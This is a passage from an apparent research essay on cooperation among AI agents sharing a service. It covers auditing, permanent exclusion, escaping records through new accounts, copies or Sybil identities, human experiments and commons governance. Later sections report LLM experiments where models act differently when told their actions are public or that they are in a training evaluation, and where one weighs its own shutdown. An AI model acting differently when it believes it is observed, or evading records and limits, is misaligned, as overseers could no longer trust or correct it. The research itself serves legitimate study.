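The result limits only the average player's incentives. In one of the paper's examples, a seller chooses between high and low quality while many buyers decide whether to buy. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so a single bit about the seller's quality is enough, however many buyers there are. Likewise, if only three of 100 operators had anything to gain by overdrawing, the group could watch just those three.

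### Auditing a few agents at random

A large group can cooperate without watching everyone all the time. Under random auditing, each player has some probability of being audited in every round, independently of the others, and an audit shows everyone what that player did. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random auditing makes almost any combination of payoffs that improves on one-round behaviour achievable when (1 − δ)N log(N)/C is close enough to zero. Their first result ruled out cooperation when the same expression without log(N) was large. So no other way of collecting the same amount of information can improve on random auditing by more than a factor of about log(N), ignoring constants. For 1,000 agents, the natural logarithm is about 7.

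The extra factor comes from how the equilibrium is constructed. Each player accumulates rewards and penalties over a long block of rounds, based only on its own audits. Occasionally a player's tally reaches a limit, and the group can no longer motivate that player. This disrupts cooperation for everyone until the block ends. With more players, at least one is more likely to reach the limit, but a little more patience, and so a longer block, keeps this unlikely.

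The operators could use a simpler scheme, in which the provider picks one agent at random each round and publishes its log. Suppose the audit never errs and the group permanently excludes any agent it catches. The probability of catching an overdrawer is then q = 1/N, and the condition δ ≥ 1/(1 + q) becomes δ ≥ N/(N + 1), which is 0.91 for ten agents and 0.99 for 100. With ten audits a round, the threshold for 100 agents would also be 0.91. So as the group grows, either the provider has to audit more agents each round or the operators have to be more patient.

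Honest mistakes hardly affect this scheme. If each agent still overdraws by accident in 2% of rounds, an honest agent in a group of 100 has only a 0.02% chance per round of being audited and found to have made a mistake. Rounded to two decimal places, the thresholds are still 0.91 and 0.99.

### Collective and targeted punishment compared

The third result concerns groups that punish collectively. In the simplest case, all players' future payoffs rise and fall together. Such groups cannot cooperate unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to N. This holds even if everyone can see exactly what each player did, because a group that punishes everyone alike needs to know only whether to punish. A group of operators with perfect logs would therefore face the same limit if it could not exclude agents individually.

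The best collective rule in a large group is to punish everyone when the number of violations reaches some cutoff. For 100 agents with 2% mistakes, shutting down the service only when at least five agents overdraw in the same round reduces accidental shutdowns from 87% of rounds to 5%. But one deliberate overdraw then raises the probability of a shutdown by only 9 percentage points. In a larger group, the cutoff has to be further above the normal number of mistakes, or accidental shutdowns do more harm than deterrence does good. One agent's overdraw then rarely determines whether the service shuts down, so the punishment has to be enormous to deter it. Since the punishment is the loss of future earnings, it can be that large only for extremely patient players.

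The table compares this rule with one random audit a round, using the earlier condition for permanent exclusion, δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f). In both cases, agents make mistakes in 2% of rounds. Under the collective rule, everyone can see exactly how many agents overdrew, and the cutoff is set to require the least patience. Average earnings are those of honest agents when the punishment is just severe enough.

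| Agents | Overdraws that shut the service | Lowest δ, collective shutdown | Average earnings | Lowest δ, one audit a round | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 2.55 | 0.91 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.97 | 1.83 | 0.99 | 2.96 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 0.999998 | 1.17 | 0.999 | 2.96 |

Collective shutdown requires less patience than auditing in the two smaller groups, because the total reflects every agent's behaviour while the audit covers only one. But at 100 agents, accidental shutdowns destroy more than half of what the group gains by cooperating. At 1,000 agents, the operators would need to expect about half a million further rounds, and even then they would earn barely more than they would without the service. With one audit a round, they would need to expect about a thousand further rounds and would keep nearly all of the gain.

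Large groups of people do seem to rely on targeted sanctions. One of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers. The federation monitors each member's sales, and a producer who breaks its rules can be searched, lose the syrup, be fined and finally lose the farm. Sugaya and Wolitzky see no sign that individual producers comply because they fear a price war. Cases like this fit the theory but don't test it, since the federation also has the government behind it. Sugaya and Wolitzky call for experiments on whether targeted sanctions do better in large groups when information is scarce.

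### Where AI agents may not fit the theory

AI agents' mistakes may not be independent, and this can make a collective rule work better. Copies of one model can misread the same error message in the same way and all overdraw in the same round. If all 100 agents do this in 2% of rounds and make no other mistakes, the service shuts by accident in 2% of rounds instead of 87%, and one deliberate overdraw raises the risk of a shutdown by 98 percentage points.

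Sugaya and Wolitzky cover part of this case. If mistakes are independent between groups of K players but not within them, their first result holds with KC in place of C. For 100 agents in ten sets of ten copies, the limit is the same as for ten independent agents with the same C. If all players' mistakes may be linked, the limit no longer depends on N. Allowing for linked mistakes weakens a proof that cooperation is impossible, but does not show that cooperation will succeed.

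Shared mistakes could also disrupt an auditing scheme. Suppose ten audits in one round all find an overdraw. A group that assumed mistakes were independent would think this almost impossible by accident, so it would reasonably suspect a conspiracy and might exclude ten honest agents. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove their result on auditing only for signals that are independent across players, and leave open whether it holds for other signals. Auditors of AI agents would therefore need to record which model each agent runs on and compare agents that share a model.

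Unlike the first result and the 2023 bound, the auditing result also requires everyone to see the findings. So a provider that keeps its logs secret may lose the benefits of auditing if the operators have to carry out the punishment themselves. Secrecy matters less if the provider can suspend accounts on its own.

Both results assume that payoffs stay within a fixed range as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that their positive result fails for firms that can win an entire market by undercutting their rivals, if the market grows with the number of firms. An agent that can send requests fast enough to take over a service built for 1,000 users may be similarly tempted. A hard cap on each account's request rate would limit the temptation, as long as an operator can't open more accounts. Exclusion after an audit has the same weakness, because an operator that can return under a new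 account loses little by being excluded.

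## Can an agent escape its record by changing its identity?

If an operator can open a new account on the ten-agent service for free, its agent gains 2 a round by overdrawing and loses nothing. Overdrawing is then the better choice at every discount factor δ, even if the group catches the agent every time. Attribution can deter an agent only if whoever meets it next knows what it did before.

When agents deal with each other in pairs, sharing records lowers the δ needed to keep them honest. Suppose 1,000 agents trade data, each with a random partner in every round. An agent can send what it promised (cooperate) or send junk (defect). Both earn 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. When every agent can look up its partner's past and refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, a cheat gains 1 once and forgoes 1 in every later round,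 so an agent does at least as well by staying honest if δ is at least 0.5. If agents recognise old partners but don't share what they know, a cheat suffers only when it meets the same victim again, which happens once in 999 rounds on average, so honesty requires a δ of at least 0.999.

### Strangers who cannot recognise each other

In anonymous random matching, players cannot tell whether they have met their partner before. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gave an example in which a community still cooperates, although each member knows only what happened in its own encounters. The community enforces cooperation through contagion, in which a player who suffers a defection defects against all later partners, who then do the same. In a group of 1,000, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, and almost everyone is defecting after about a dozen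 rounds. Nobody knows who defected first, but that player soon meets defectors in almost every match.

The victims must also be willing to spread the punishment. A victim may prefer to keep cooperating, because this can slow the collapse of trade that would destroy its own earnings. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, addressed this by letting all players see the same random number each round, with everyone returning to cooperation when certain values come up. The group can then make the punishment severe enough to deter cheats but mild enough for victims to join in. He also showed that patient players can sustain cooperation without the random number.

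Ellison also found that contagion can survive a little noise, but this depends on how many mistakes the whole group makes. If each of ten agents defects by accident once in 100,000 rounds, the group has about 10,000 rounds to recover between mistakes. If each of 1,000 agents defects by accident in 2% of rounds, about 20 do so every round, and the group never recovers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that Ellison's result assumes that the error rate shrinks to zero before the group grows, and that anonymous cooperation becomes worthless if the group grows first.

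### A few players who always defect

Ellison warned that contagion would not support cooperation if a single player were "crazy" and always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved more generally that rational players in a large anonymous group almost always defect if the group may contain such players. Their result covers every strategy the players might use and every discount factor.

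The theorem has several conditions. A player's payoff must depend only on its own action and on how many others take each action, so nobody can treat one player differently from another. Bad players always take the same action, and that action must earn more than any other action taken in the same round. Defecting meets this condition in the trading example. The number of bad players must also be uncertain, with n of them about as likely as n + 1. This is true of a large group if each player independently has, say, a 2% chance of being bad.

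Cooperation fails because a rational player can imitate a bad one. A group with n bad players and one imitator behaves exactly like a group with n + 1 bad players. Since n and n + 1 bad players are about equally likely, the imitator can expect to earn almost as much as bad players normally do. Rational players must therefore earn nearly as much as bad ones in equilibrium, or they would imitate them. But a bad player earns more than a rational one whenever the rational one cooperates, so the rational players can't cooperate often.

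With the trading payoffs and a 2% chance that each player is bad, the theorem implies that rational players cooperate in at most about 36% of rounds in a group of 1,000, and 4% in a group of 100,000. It gives no limit for a group of 100. It also gives no limit if everyone knows exactly how many bad players there are, because one imitator would then change the count.

Better logs alone do not solve this problem, because the theorem holds even if everyone sees exactly what every player did. A public log may prove that agent 7 has defected in every round, but that doesn't help an agent that can't tell whether its current partner is agent 7.

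Once players can recognise their partners before they act, each pair can treat its dealings as a separate game, and bad players no longer ruin cooperation among the rest. This is the arrangement that required a δ of 0.999 in a group of 1,000. The working paper *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that visible identities alone don't help much when the group is large relative to the players' patience. It suggests that a community can split into smaller groups, though it would lose some gains from trade.

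A label that others can read makes a much bigger difference. Kandori showed that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with its behaviour. The group may also need to penalise members with bad labels, not just reward those with good ones. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022), a large population that includes people who never contribute cannot fund a public good through voluntary contributions, even if it pays contributors, but it can if it is able to penalise those who don't contribute.

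### When a new name costs nothing

A bad label has no effect if an agent can discard it by taking a new identity. Friedman and Resnick recount a newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out and banished her, she joined other groups with new stories.

Their model uses the trading payoffs above. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. A fixed share of players leaves for good each round and newcomers replace them, so a cheater with a new name looks like a genuine newcomer. If names were permanent, players could deter cheating by defecting for one round against anyone who had just cheated. When new names are free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by changing names.

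The players can remove the temptation to cheat and change names by requiring newcomers to cooperate with established partners, who often defect against them. If 10% of players leave each round, established players need to defect against newcomers in about 58% of rounds. A cheat that changes its name then loses as much on average as it gained by cheating.

Honest newcomers pay the same dues. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 relative to cooperation and the established player gains only 1, so the group loses 1. Average earnings fall from 1 to 0.95 a round with 10% turnover, and to 0.86 with 25%. Dues therefore reduce earnings slightly when agents stay for a long time and substantially when they stay for only a few rounds.

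Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one in which every newcomer is distrusted. The seemingly fairer rule of distrusting newcomers only after a round in which someone cheated would make almost no difference, because if 1,000 agents each make mistakes in 2% of rounds, only about one round in 600 million has no defections. Real communities also put newcomers at a disadvantage. On eBay, sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and among traders of Magic cards, the one without a reputation had to send first.

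### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

The provider of the ten-agent service could instead charge a fee F for each new account. If the group catches overdrawing with probability q and never accuses an honest agent, the fee deters overdrawing when δqF is at least 2. At δ = 0.9, F must be about 2.2 if the group catches every overdraw and 4.4 if it catches half. At 4.4, an operator that needs the service for only two rounds would stay away, because access is worth just 3.8 to it. If the group catches only a tenth, the fee must be about 22, and nobody would join because access is worth only 20 even to an operator that plans to stay forever. In general, the fee works only when δ ≥ 1/(1 + q), the same condition as for permanent exclusion, so it can make up for accounts being easy to replace but not for poor detection.

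Fees also have to be high enough to deter the richest participant. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players have a 10% chance of leaving each round, and money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Deterring the rich would take a fee of about 111, but a poor player can expect to earn at most about 10 in total. Returning the fees to existing members would keep the money in the group, but people who expect to leave soon would still lose, and others would have a reason to stay just to collect the fees.

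Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that are free but irreplaceable. An intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a collection of support groups. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary check that the person has not already had one, without learning which pseudonym the person will use. People can still use uncertified names, but others distrust them, so anyone who means to behave well takes the certified one. In the model, this restores almost complete cooperation without dues or fees. It is difficult to choose how broad an arena should be. A broader arena makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also links information that the owner may have good reason to keep separate, such as membership of Alcoholics Anonymous.

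This scheme relies on each person having one true identity to show the intermediary. A copied AI agent has no such identity, so the certificate would have to go to a person or company behind it. Since companies are fairly easy to set up, the intermediary might also have to check who owns them.

One party can also use many names at the same time. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, a term from a 2002 paper by John Douceur. An operator with ten accounts on the shared service can send 1,000 requests a minute while each account stays within its limit of 100. Even a perfect record of every account would show ten compliant agents. Sybil accounts also weaken fines that a group divides among its other members, since an operator that controls five of a group's ten accounts gets back four ninths of every fine it pays. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which someone defrauded Spotify of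 millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. An entry fee makes each extra account more expensive, but a wealthy attacker may still find it worth paying. A reliable limit of one account per party stops the attack.

### Which agent is the same agent?

A person who cheats and then changes names is still the same person, but with AI agents it can be unclear which one cheated. If an instance overdraws and its operator then makes ten copies of it, all ten share that past, and a record attached to only one lets the other nine escape it. If instead one of the copies overdraws later, a record attached to all ten blames nine agents for something they didn't do. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent ID could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. That would preserve the record of which agent came from which, but someone would still have to decide which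 of them should be held responsible.

Cooperation also depends on how much an agent cares about the reputation of its future continuations. Perrault and Wilder see indifference to it as a possible obstacle. In the ten-agent example, an agent that gives its continuation in the next round a weight w, between 0 and 1, acts as if its discount factor were δw. With perfect detection and permanent exclusion, restraint requires δw to be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9 and w = 0.5, δw is 0.45, so the agent overdraws.

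Such an agent might still cooperate for other reasons. Perrault and Wilder discuss agents that value their group's success for its own sake, and agents similar enough to coordinate by predicting each other. The weight w may not be a stable property of a model, since one model in their experiment treated its "continuation" differently from its "fork" although only the word had changed.

The designers of a record therefore have to choose what to attach it to.

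| Record attached to | Who bears the punishment | Who may be wrongly blamed | How to escape the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy | Later copies, if they inherit the record | End the instance and start another |
| Model | Everyone who uses the model, and its developer | Operators whose own agents behaved well | Switch models, or release a new version |
| Operator | The person or organisation that runs the agent, and its customers | Innocent customers, or an operator whose agent an outsider hijacked | Operate through a new company |

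Records attached to individual instances are the most precise, but they last only as long as the instance. Even with permanent names, full cooperation in Friedman and Resnick's model requires players to stay for at least two rounds on average, so agents whose operators shut them down after a single job can't achieve it.

If a record is attached to the model, everyone who uses the model suffers for any one user's misconduct. If 200 operators run agents on one model, an operator that overdraws keeps the whole gain and bears only a small part of the damage to the model's reputation. Such a record is still useful when the fault lies in the model, because it gives people reason to be wary of instances that haven't misbehaved yet. Retraining makes the record harder to interpret. If each new version starts with a clean record, the developer can escape a bad one with a trivial update, but if the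 record carries over, people may go on distrusting a model after the developer has fixed it.

The operator is still usually the best target for deterrence, and keeping a record on the operator also lets the group gather evidence faster. In the earlier example of long reviews, the group needed about 1,000 rounds to tell honest agents from overdrawers reliably. If an operator has 100 agents that all behave alike, and false flags are independent, the group can gather the same amount of evidence in ten rounds. At δ = 0.99, a loss ten rounds away still counts for 90% of its size, whereas one 1,000 rounds away counts for almost nothing. The group would have to judge operators by their rate of flags, because at a false-flag rate of 5%, an honest operator with 100 agents would receive at least one false flag in 99% of rounds.

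The main injustice is to the operator's other customers. If one customer tells a travel company's booking agent to ignore the limits, the company may lose access for everyone it serves. But if the company logs which customer each instance was working for, it can find that customer and drop them.

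## What do experiments with people show about monitoring and patience?

Experimenters can't easily make people more patient, but they can control how likely two people are to meet again. In the usual design, two people play a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round a computer continues the game with a fixed probability that both players know. This probability serves as the discount factor δ. When the game ends, everyone starts another with a new partner.

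### The chance of another round

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 such experiments, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Partners always saw each other's choices without error. The table gives the paper's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a match. The estimates assume that a player who cheats a cooperative partner gains half as much as mutual cooperation is worth, and that the cheated player loses the same amount.

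| Chance of another round (δ) | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People new to the game hardly respond to δ, but by the fifteenth match the gap in cooperation between the highest and lowest δ has grown from about 14 percentage points to 61. The first experiments of this kind, around 1980, found only a weak effect, probably because participants played just one match under each set of conditions. The figures for the fifteenth match are less certain, because fewer than half of the participants played that many matches.

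*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found that people cooperated more in games with a random end than in games of the same expected length with a known last round. The prospect of another round therefore matters in itself, apart from the longer games that a high δ brings. However, a later experiment on contributions to a public good found no such difference in the average level of cooperation, and Dal Bó and Fréchette think the question needs more work.

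The theory is good at predicting when cooperation will fail. By the seventh match, only 14% of people opened with cooperation in experiments where no equilibrium supported it, compared with 49% where one did. But cooperation rates varied widely among the experiments where an equilibrium supported it. In one with δ = 0.875 and little to gain from cheating, 86% cooperated, while hardly anyone did in another with δ = 0.75.

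In the second experiment, a cooperator with a cheating partner lost eight times what mutual cooperation was worth. This loss doesn't affect the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium, but it matters to someone who isn't sure what the partner will do. In the earlier example of agents trading data, a cheat gains 1 and its victim loses 1, so a fixed pair can sustain cooperation at any δ of at least 0.5. Suppose an agent thinks its partner either always defects or cooperates until someone cheats. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the second is at least 67% likely. At δ = 0.9, 11% is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where cooperating was worthwhile even for people with serious doubts about their partners. A group that makes its penalties just severe enough to satisfy the equilibrium condition should therefore not expect much cooperation.

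### Noisy signals

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) varied monitoring and kept δ at 0.9. Their 206 participants at New York University played in one of three conditions. In the first, players saw their partner's choice exactly. In the second, they saw a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both signals. In the third, the signals had the same error rate, but each player saw only the signal about the other. Average payoffs were the same in all three conditions.

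Noise did not reduce cooperation. Over the last four matches, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with perfect monitoring, 58% with noisy public signals and 46% with noisy private ones. Only the difference between perfect monitoring and public signals was statistically significant. The result for private signals is the most surprising, because in theory players who can't see each other's signals need a complicated randomised strategy to cooperate at all.

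People kept cooperating under noisy monitoring by overlooking single bad signals. If both players had stopped cooperating for good after the first bad public signal, they would have kept only 37% of the gain from cooperation. The most common cooperative strategies in both noisy conditions involved waiting for more evidence, while none of those under perfect monitoring did. This fits the theoretical result that permanent exclusion after one bad signal is wasteful.

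The details fit the theory less well. In one simple equilibrium that exists in all three conditions, players must react more strongly to each signal when signals are noisy, because each signal is weaker evidence of cheating and a milder reaction would not deter it. Participants instead reacted less strongly when signals were noisy. An experiment by Matsushima and Toyama (2013), which Aoyagi and colleagues discuss, found the same tendency.

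Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a little noise raises or lowers cooperation. In Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), cooperation fell steadily as noise increased. Players saw a single number that depended on both choices and did not show who had defected. The theory predicts trouble with this kind of signal, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. In most experiments with pairs, attribution is trivial because a bad signal about the other player can only concern one person. These experiments are good tests of noise and patience, but we can learn little from them about finding one overdrawer among ten.

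Real cartels seem to want better monitoring than these laboratory results suggest they need. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research showing that cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins worked hard to share members' sales figures. The firms also transferred profits by selling to one another, much as the fines in the ten-agent example move money from a flagged agent to the others.

### Punishing the wrong person

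In a public good game, each member of a group decides whether to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Some versions let members spend money to reduce the earnings of others, usually those who haven't paid. Ambrus and Greiner tested such punishment over many rounds in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012). When members saw each other's contributions accurately, more severe punishment led to higher earnings, even after subtracting its cost.

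But when a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as a free rider, an ordinary punishment option lowered earnings, even in the long run. With a very severe option, earnings were about the same as without punishment, because its benefits roughly equalled its costs.

This is much worse than the formulas for the ten agents suggest. If a monitor always catches overdrawing and wrongly flags 10% of honest agents, the smallest punishment that deters overdrawing takes only about 0.22 a round from an honest agent, out of the 2 it gains from access. But those formulas assume that the group follows an agreed rule and punishes no more than deterrence requires, whereas in the experiment each person decided whom to punish and how often.

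Agreeing on a procedure for punishment seems to help. In Ambrus and Greiner (2015), *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, members voted on each punishment, and a majority had to approve it. Cooperation and earnings were higher than with individual punishment, whether or not members saw contributions accurately, mainly because voting reduced "anti-social" punishment of people who had contributed. Operators of a shared service would probably also do better to agree on a procedure than to retaliate individually.

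### Strangers and small groups

Experiments have also tested whether contagion can sustain cooperation among anonymous strangers. Duffy and Ochs (2009), as summarised by Aoyagi and colleagues, compared fixed pairs with groups of 6 and 14 whose members met a random partner in each round. Cooperation became common in the fixed pairs, but the groups could not sustain it, even when δ was high enough for contagion to work in theory.

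Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, found that anonymous strangers in groups of four could sustain some cooperation. Some forms of monitoring and punishment raised cooperation significantly, although full cooperation was an equilibrium in every version of the game. Most participants punished selectively, which may help explain why contagion works poorly with people, since it requires a victim to defect against partners who have done nothing wrong.

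*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) studies identity in a more complex game called Clean Up. Five players move around a small virtual world with an orchard and a river, and earn a point for each apple they pick. Pollution builds up in the river, and the dirtier the river is, the more slowly apples grow back. Anyone can clean it, but they have to leave the orchard to do so. A player can also spend 4 points to take 40 from someone else.

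Each player had a considerable incentive to leave the cleaning to others. When all five players cleaned the river a lot, they picked about 372 apples each. When only one neglected it, that player picked about 466, and when all five neglected it, they picked about 110 each.

The 120 participants, recruited at University College London, played seven two-minute games in each of two conditions. In the anonymous condition, the other four players all had the same colour, and players could see a record of only their own cleaning. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and a display showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. Groups spent 396 steps cleaning and earned 1,227 points in the identifiable condition, compared with 337 steps and 982 points in the anonymous condition.

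Identifiability therefore raised cleaning by about 18% and earnings by 25%. Earnings seem to have risen more than cleaning partly because of better coordination, since identifiable groups took turns at the river somewhat more, and groups that took turns earned more. Anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones, so *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later write-up of the experiment, overstates the effect when it concludes that anonymity "destroys" cooperation.

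The experiment also can't separate the effect of recognising people from that of seeing their records, because both changed at once. Participants did report caring more about what others thought of their cleaning in the identifiable condition, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8. But being identifiable also makes it easier for others to take points from the right person.

McKee and colleagues then trained 120 artificial agents to play the game by trial and error. The agents earned rewards for apples. To represent a concern for reputation, the researchers also deducted some reward from agents that cleaned less than the group's average, and a much smaller amount from those that cleaned more. In the anonymous version, an agent received information about another's cleaning only when the two were close together. Groups earned 604 points when identifiable and 339 when anonymous.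 The agents also learned to take turns, although they were not directly rewarded for doing so.

In the model, a dislike of falling behind one's peers and good information about them are enough to produce the pattern seen in people. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show people cooperate for the same reason. They also note that most learning algorithms do not cooperate in Clean Up at all. Several that do have other built-in motives, such as a dislike of unequal rewards, which should work just as well when players are anonymous.

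### Forests, water and fisheries

Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. She identified eight design principles in the lasting ones:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for users in changing those rules
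- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or serious offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise
- several layers of organisation for larger systems

Graduated sanctions make sense if monitors sometimes make mistakes. A small first penalty does little harm to an honest user, while someone who keeps breaking the rules eventually faces a large penalty. Graduated sanctions are closer to the long reviews in the theory than to permanent exclusion after a single flag.

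Lasting institutions also tend to make monitoring easy. When farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next farmer in line has good reason to notice if the current one takes too long. Hughes and colleagues cite a later finding by Ostrom that fishery rules more often limit where, when and how people may fish than how much they may catch. A boat in the wrong place is presumably easier to spot, and to link to its owner, than a catch that is slightly too big.

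Ostrom's evidence comes from case studies, so it can't show that monitoring caused the success. A well-organised village may monitor its forest but keep it in good condition for other reasons. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, addressed part of this problem by studying 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They used a public good game to identify conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. They also asked members how much time they spent on patrol, and measured the condition of each group's forest.

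Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol. Patrolling takes the patroller's time while everyone gets the benefit, so it is hard to explain why anyone does it if people care only about their own earnings. The study suggests that the system depends on some people being willing to patrol anyway. But this is a correlation, and living in a group with a healthy forest may itself make people more cooperative.

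*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated randomised trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The researchers introduced community monitoring of forests or water in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 monitored regularly over a year. On average, use of the resource fell and users became more satisfied and better informed, but the effects were modest.

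These trials are the best evidence that monitoring itself helps, even when outsiders introduce it. They provide much less evidence about attribution. In Peru, for example, satellite alerts showed patrols where someone had recently cleared trees, but not who had done it. A year may also be too short for users to learn whether rule-breakers face any consequences.

### Why AI agents may behave differently

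The effect of δ on people depends heavily on experience. An agent instance that starts each job with no memory of earlier ones may respond to future consequences as weakly as a person in a first match. Training may make up for this, since a language model's training data probably includes a good deal about repeated games, but we can't learn whether it does from experiments with people.

People also have motives that an AI agent may lack. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, where people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots, some of the people had a persistent bias towards cooperation. The agents in Clean Up had a concern for reputation only because their designers gave them one. A language model trained on human writing may imitate such motives, but it may also drop them when its instructions reward finishing a task quickly.

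In the laboratory, each participant keeps one seat throughout, but an operator of AI agents may be able to open extra or replacement accounts. The laboratory results on identifiability therefore apply only to services that prevent operators from doing so.

AI agents could also do better than people. If their operators first agreed on a rule based on the number of flags over 1,000 rounds, a group of agents could follow it and never punish out of anger. That would avoid much of the damage that Ambrus and Greiner observed.

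## Do AI agents cooperate more when their actions are visible and have later consequences?

Language-model agents often cooperate somewhat more when told in their prompt that others will see what they do, though some models hardly change. There is much less evidence on the effect of later consequences, because experimenters rarely change how much later rounds matter while keeping everything else the same.

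### Credits for oneself or for another agent

Perrault and Wilder placed agents in a fictional economy. Each agent has a balance of credits and pays 10 credits for computing at the end of every round. The platform permanently shuts down any agent whose balance falls below zero. An agent has to choose between two packages of work, each of which pays certain amounts to that agent and to another.

Some choices involve only credits. One package might pay the other agent 40 credits and this agent nothing, while the alternative pays only this agent. The researchers varied the amounts to estimate how much a model values another agent's credits compared with its own. Other choices involve survival. An agent with 9 credits can earn 1 more, which just covers its upkeep, or accept shutdown so that the other agent receives 10,000. A third kind of choice involves the work itself. For example, GPT-5.6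 Sol prefers labelling data to tutoring, so the researchers could see whether it would take on some tutoring to spare the other agent more of it.

In the baseline setting, the prompt says the other agent will not learn about the choice. In the "actions are public" setting, it says future partners can see all choices. In the "repeated evaluation" setting, it says the agent is in a simulated evaluation used for training, and that its reward is the number of credits it accumulates, averaged over many runs.

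| Model | Baseline | Actions are public | Repeated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Values others' credits as much as its own if they are copies of it or share its goals, and less otherwise | Gives others more credits and more of the work they prefer, but is no more cooperative about shutdowns | Gives up much less in almost every case |
| GLM 5.3 | Broadly similar to Sol, with some concern for keeping any other agent running | Gives more credits and preferred work to agents unlike itself, with little change on shutdowns | Less cooperative towards everyone |
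| Claude Fable 5.1 | Values almost everyone's credits as much as its own, and accepts its own shutdown for another's benefit | Little change | Values its copies' credits more than other agents' |

Sol and GLM reacted to visibility much as a theory of reputation would predict. Most of GLM's change came from responses that explicitly cited reputation or reciprocity, although Sol's reasoning summaries often mentioned neither. Fable was already so generous in the baseline that visibility could hardly have made it more so. It is harder to explain why Sol remained just as willing to let another agent shut down in exchange for 100 credits, since this should damage its reputation more than keeping a few credits.

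The repeated evaluation setting gives the agent a new goal and tells it that it is being tested, so it does not cleanly test patience. Perrault and Wilder designed it to find out whether agents would cooperate with copies whose behaviour they could predict, and only Fable showed signs of this. In the public setting, each prompt describes the first round and asks for one choice, so the agent never meets a partner who has seen its record. The experiment shows how models react to a sentence about later consequences, but not whether they learn from those consequences.

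### Having a record and reading one

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested a similar announcement on five small open models, which played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against strangers. Two cooperators earned 3 each and two defectors earned 1 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing. In half of the trials, the prompt said that future opponents would see the agent's choice, and that the agent's public score would rise by 1 for cooperating and fall by 1 for defecting. In the other half, the prompt said that the choice was anonymous.

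The public record raised cooperation by 12 percentage points among three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but by only 4 points among two models with ordinary instruction training.

The partner's record had a much larger effect. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and the other two models 37 points more often. Defecting leaves an agent's score 2 points lower than cooperating would. If cooperation rises evenly with the score, each later partner is then about 13 percentage points less likely to cooperate, which lowers the payoff of an agent that itself cooperates by about 0.4 per encounter. Defecting gains at most 2, so the agent would lose its gain within about five encounters if the lower score stayed on its record. However, the prompt did not say how many future opponents there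 would be, so we can't tell whether the models reacted too little.

### Individual contributions or only the average

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran groups of ten agents through ten rounds of a public goods game. Each agent started with 10 tokens and decided each round what share of its wealth to put into a common pool. The game tripled the pool and split it equally among the ten agents, so an agent got back only 0.3 of each token it put in. In the public condition, agents saw what each member had contributed in the previous round. In the anonymous condition, they saw only the group's average.

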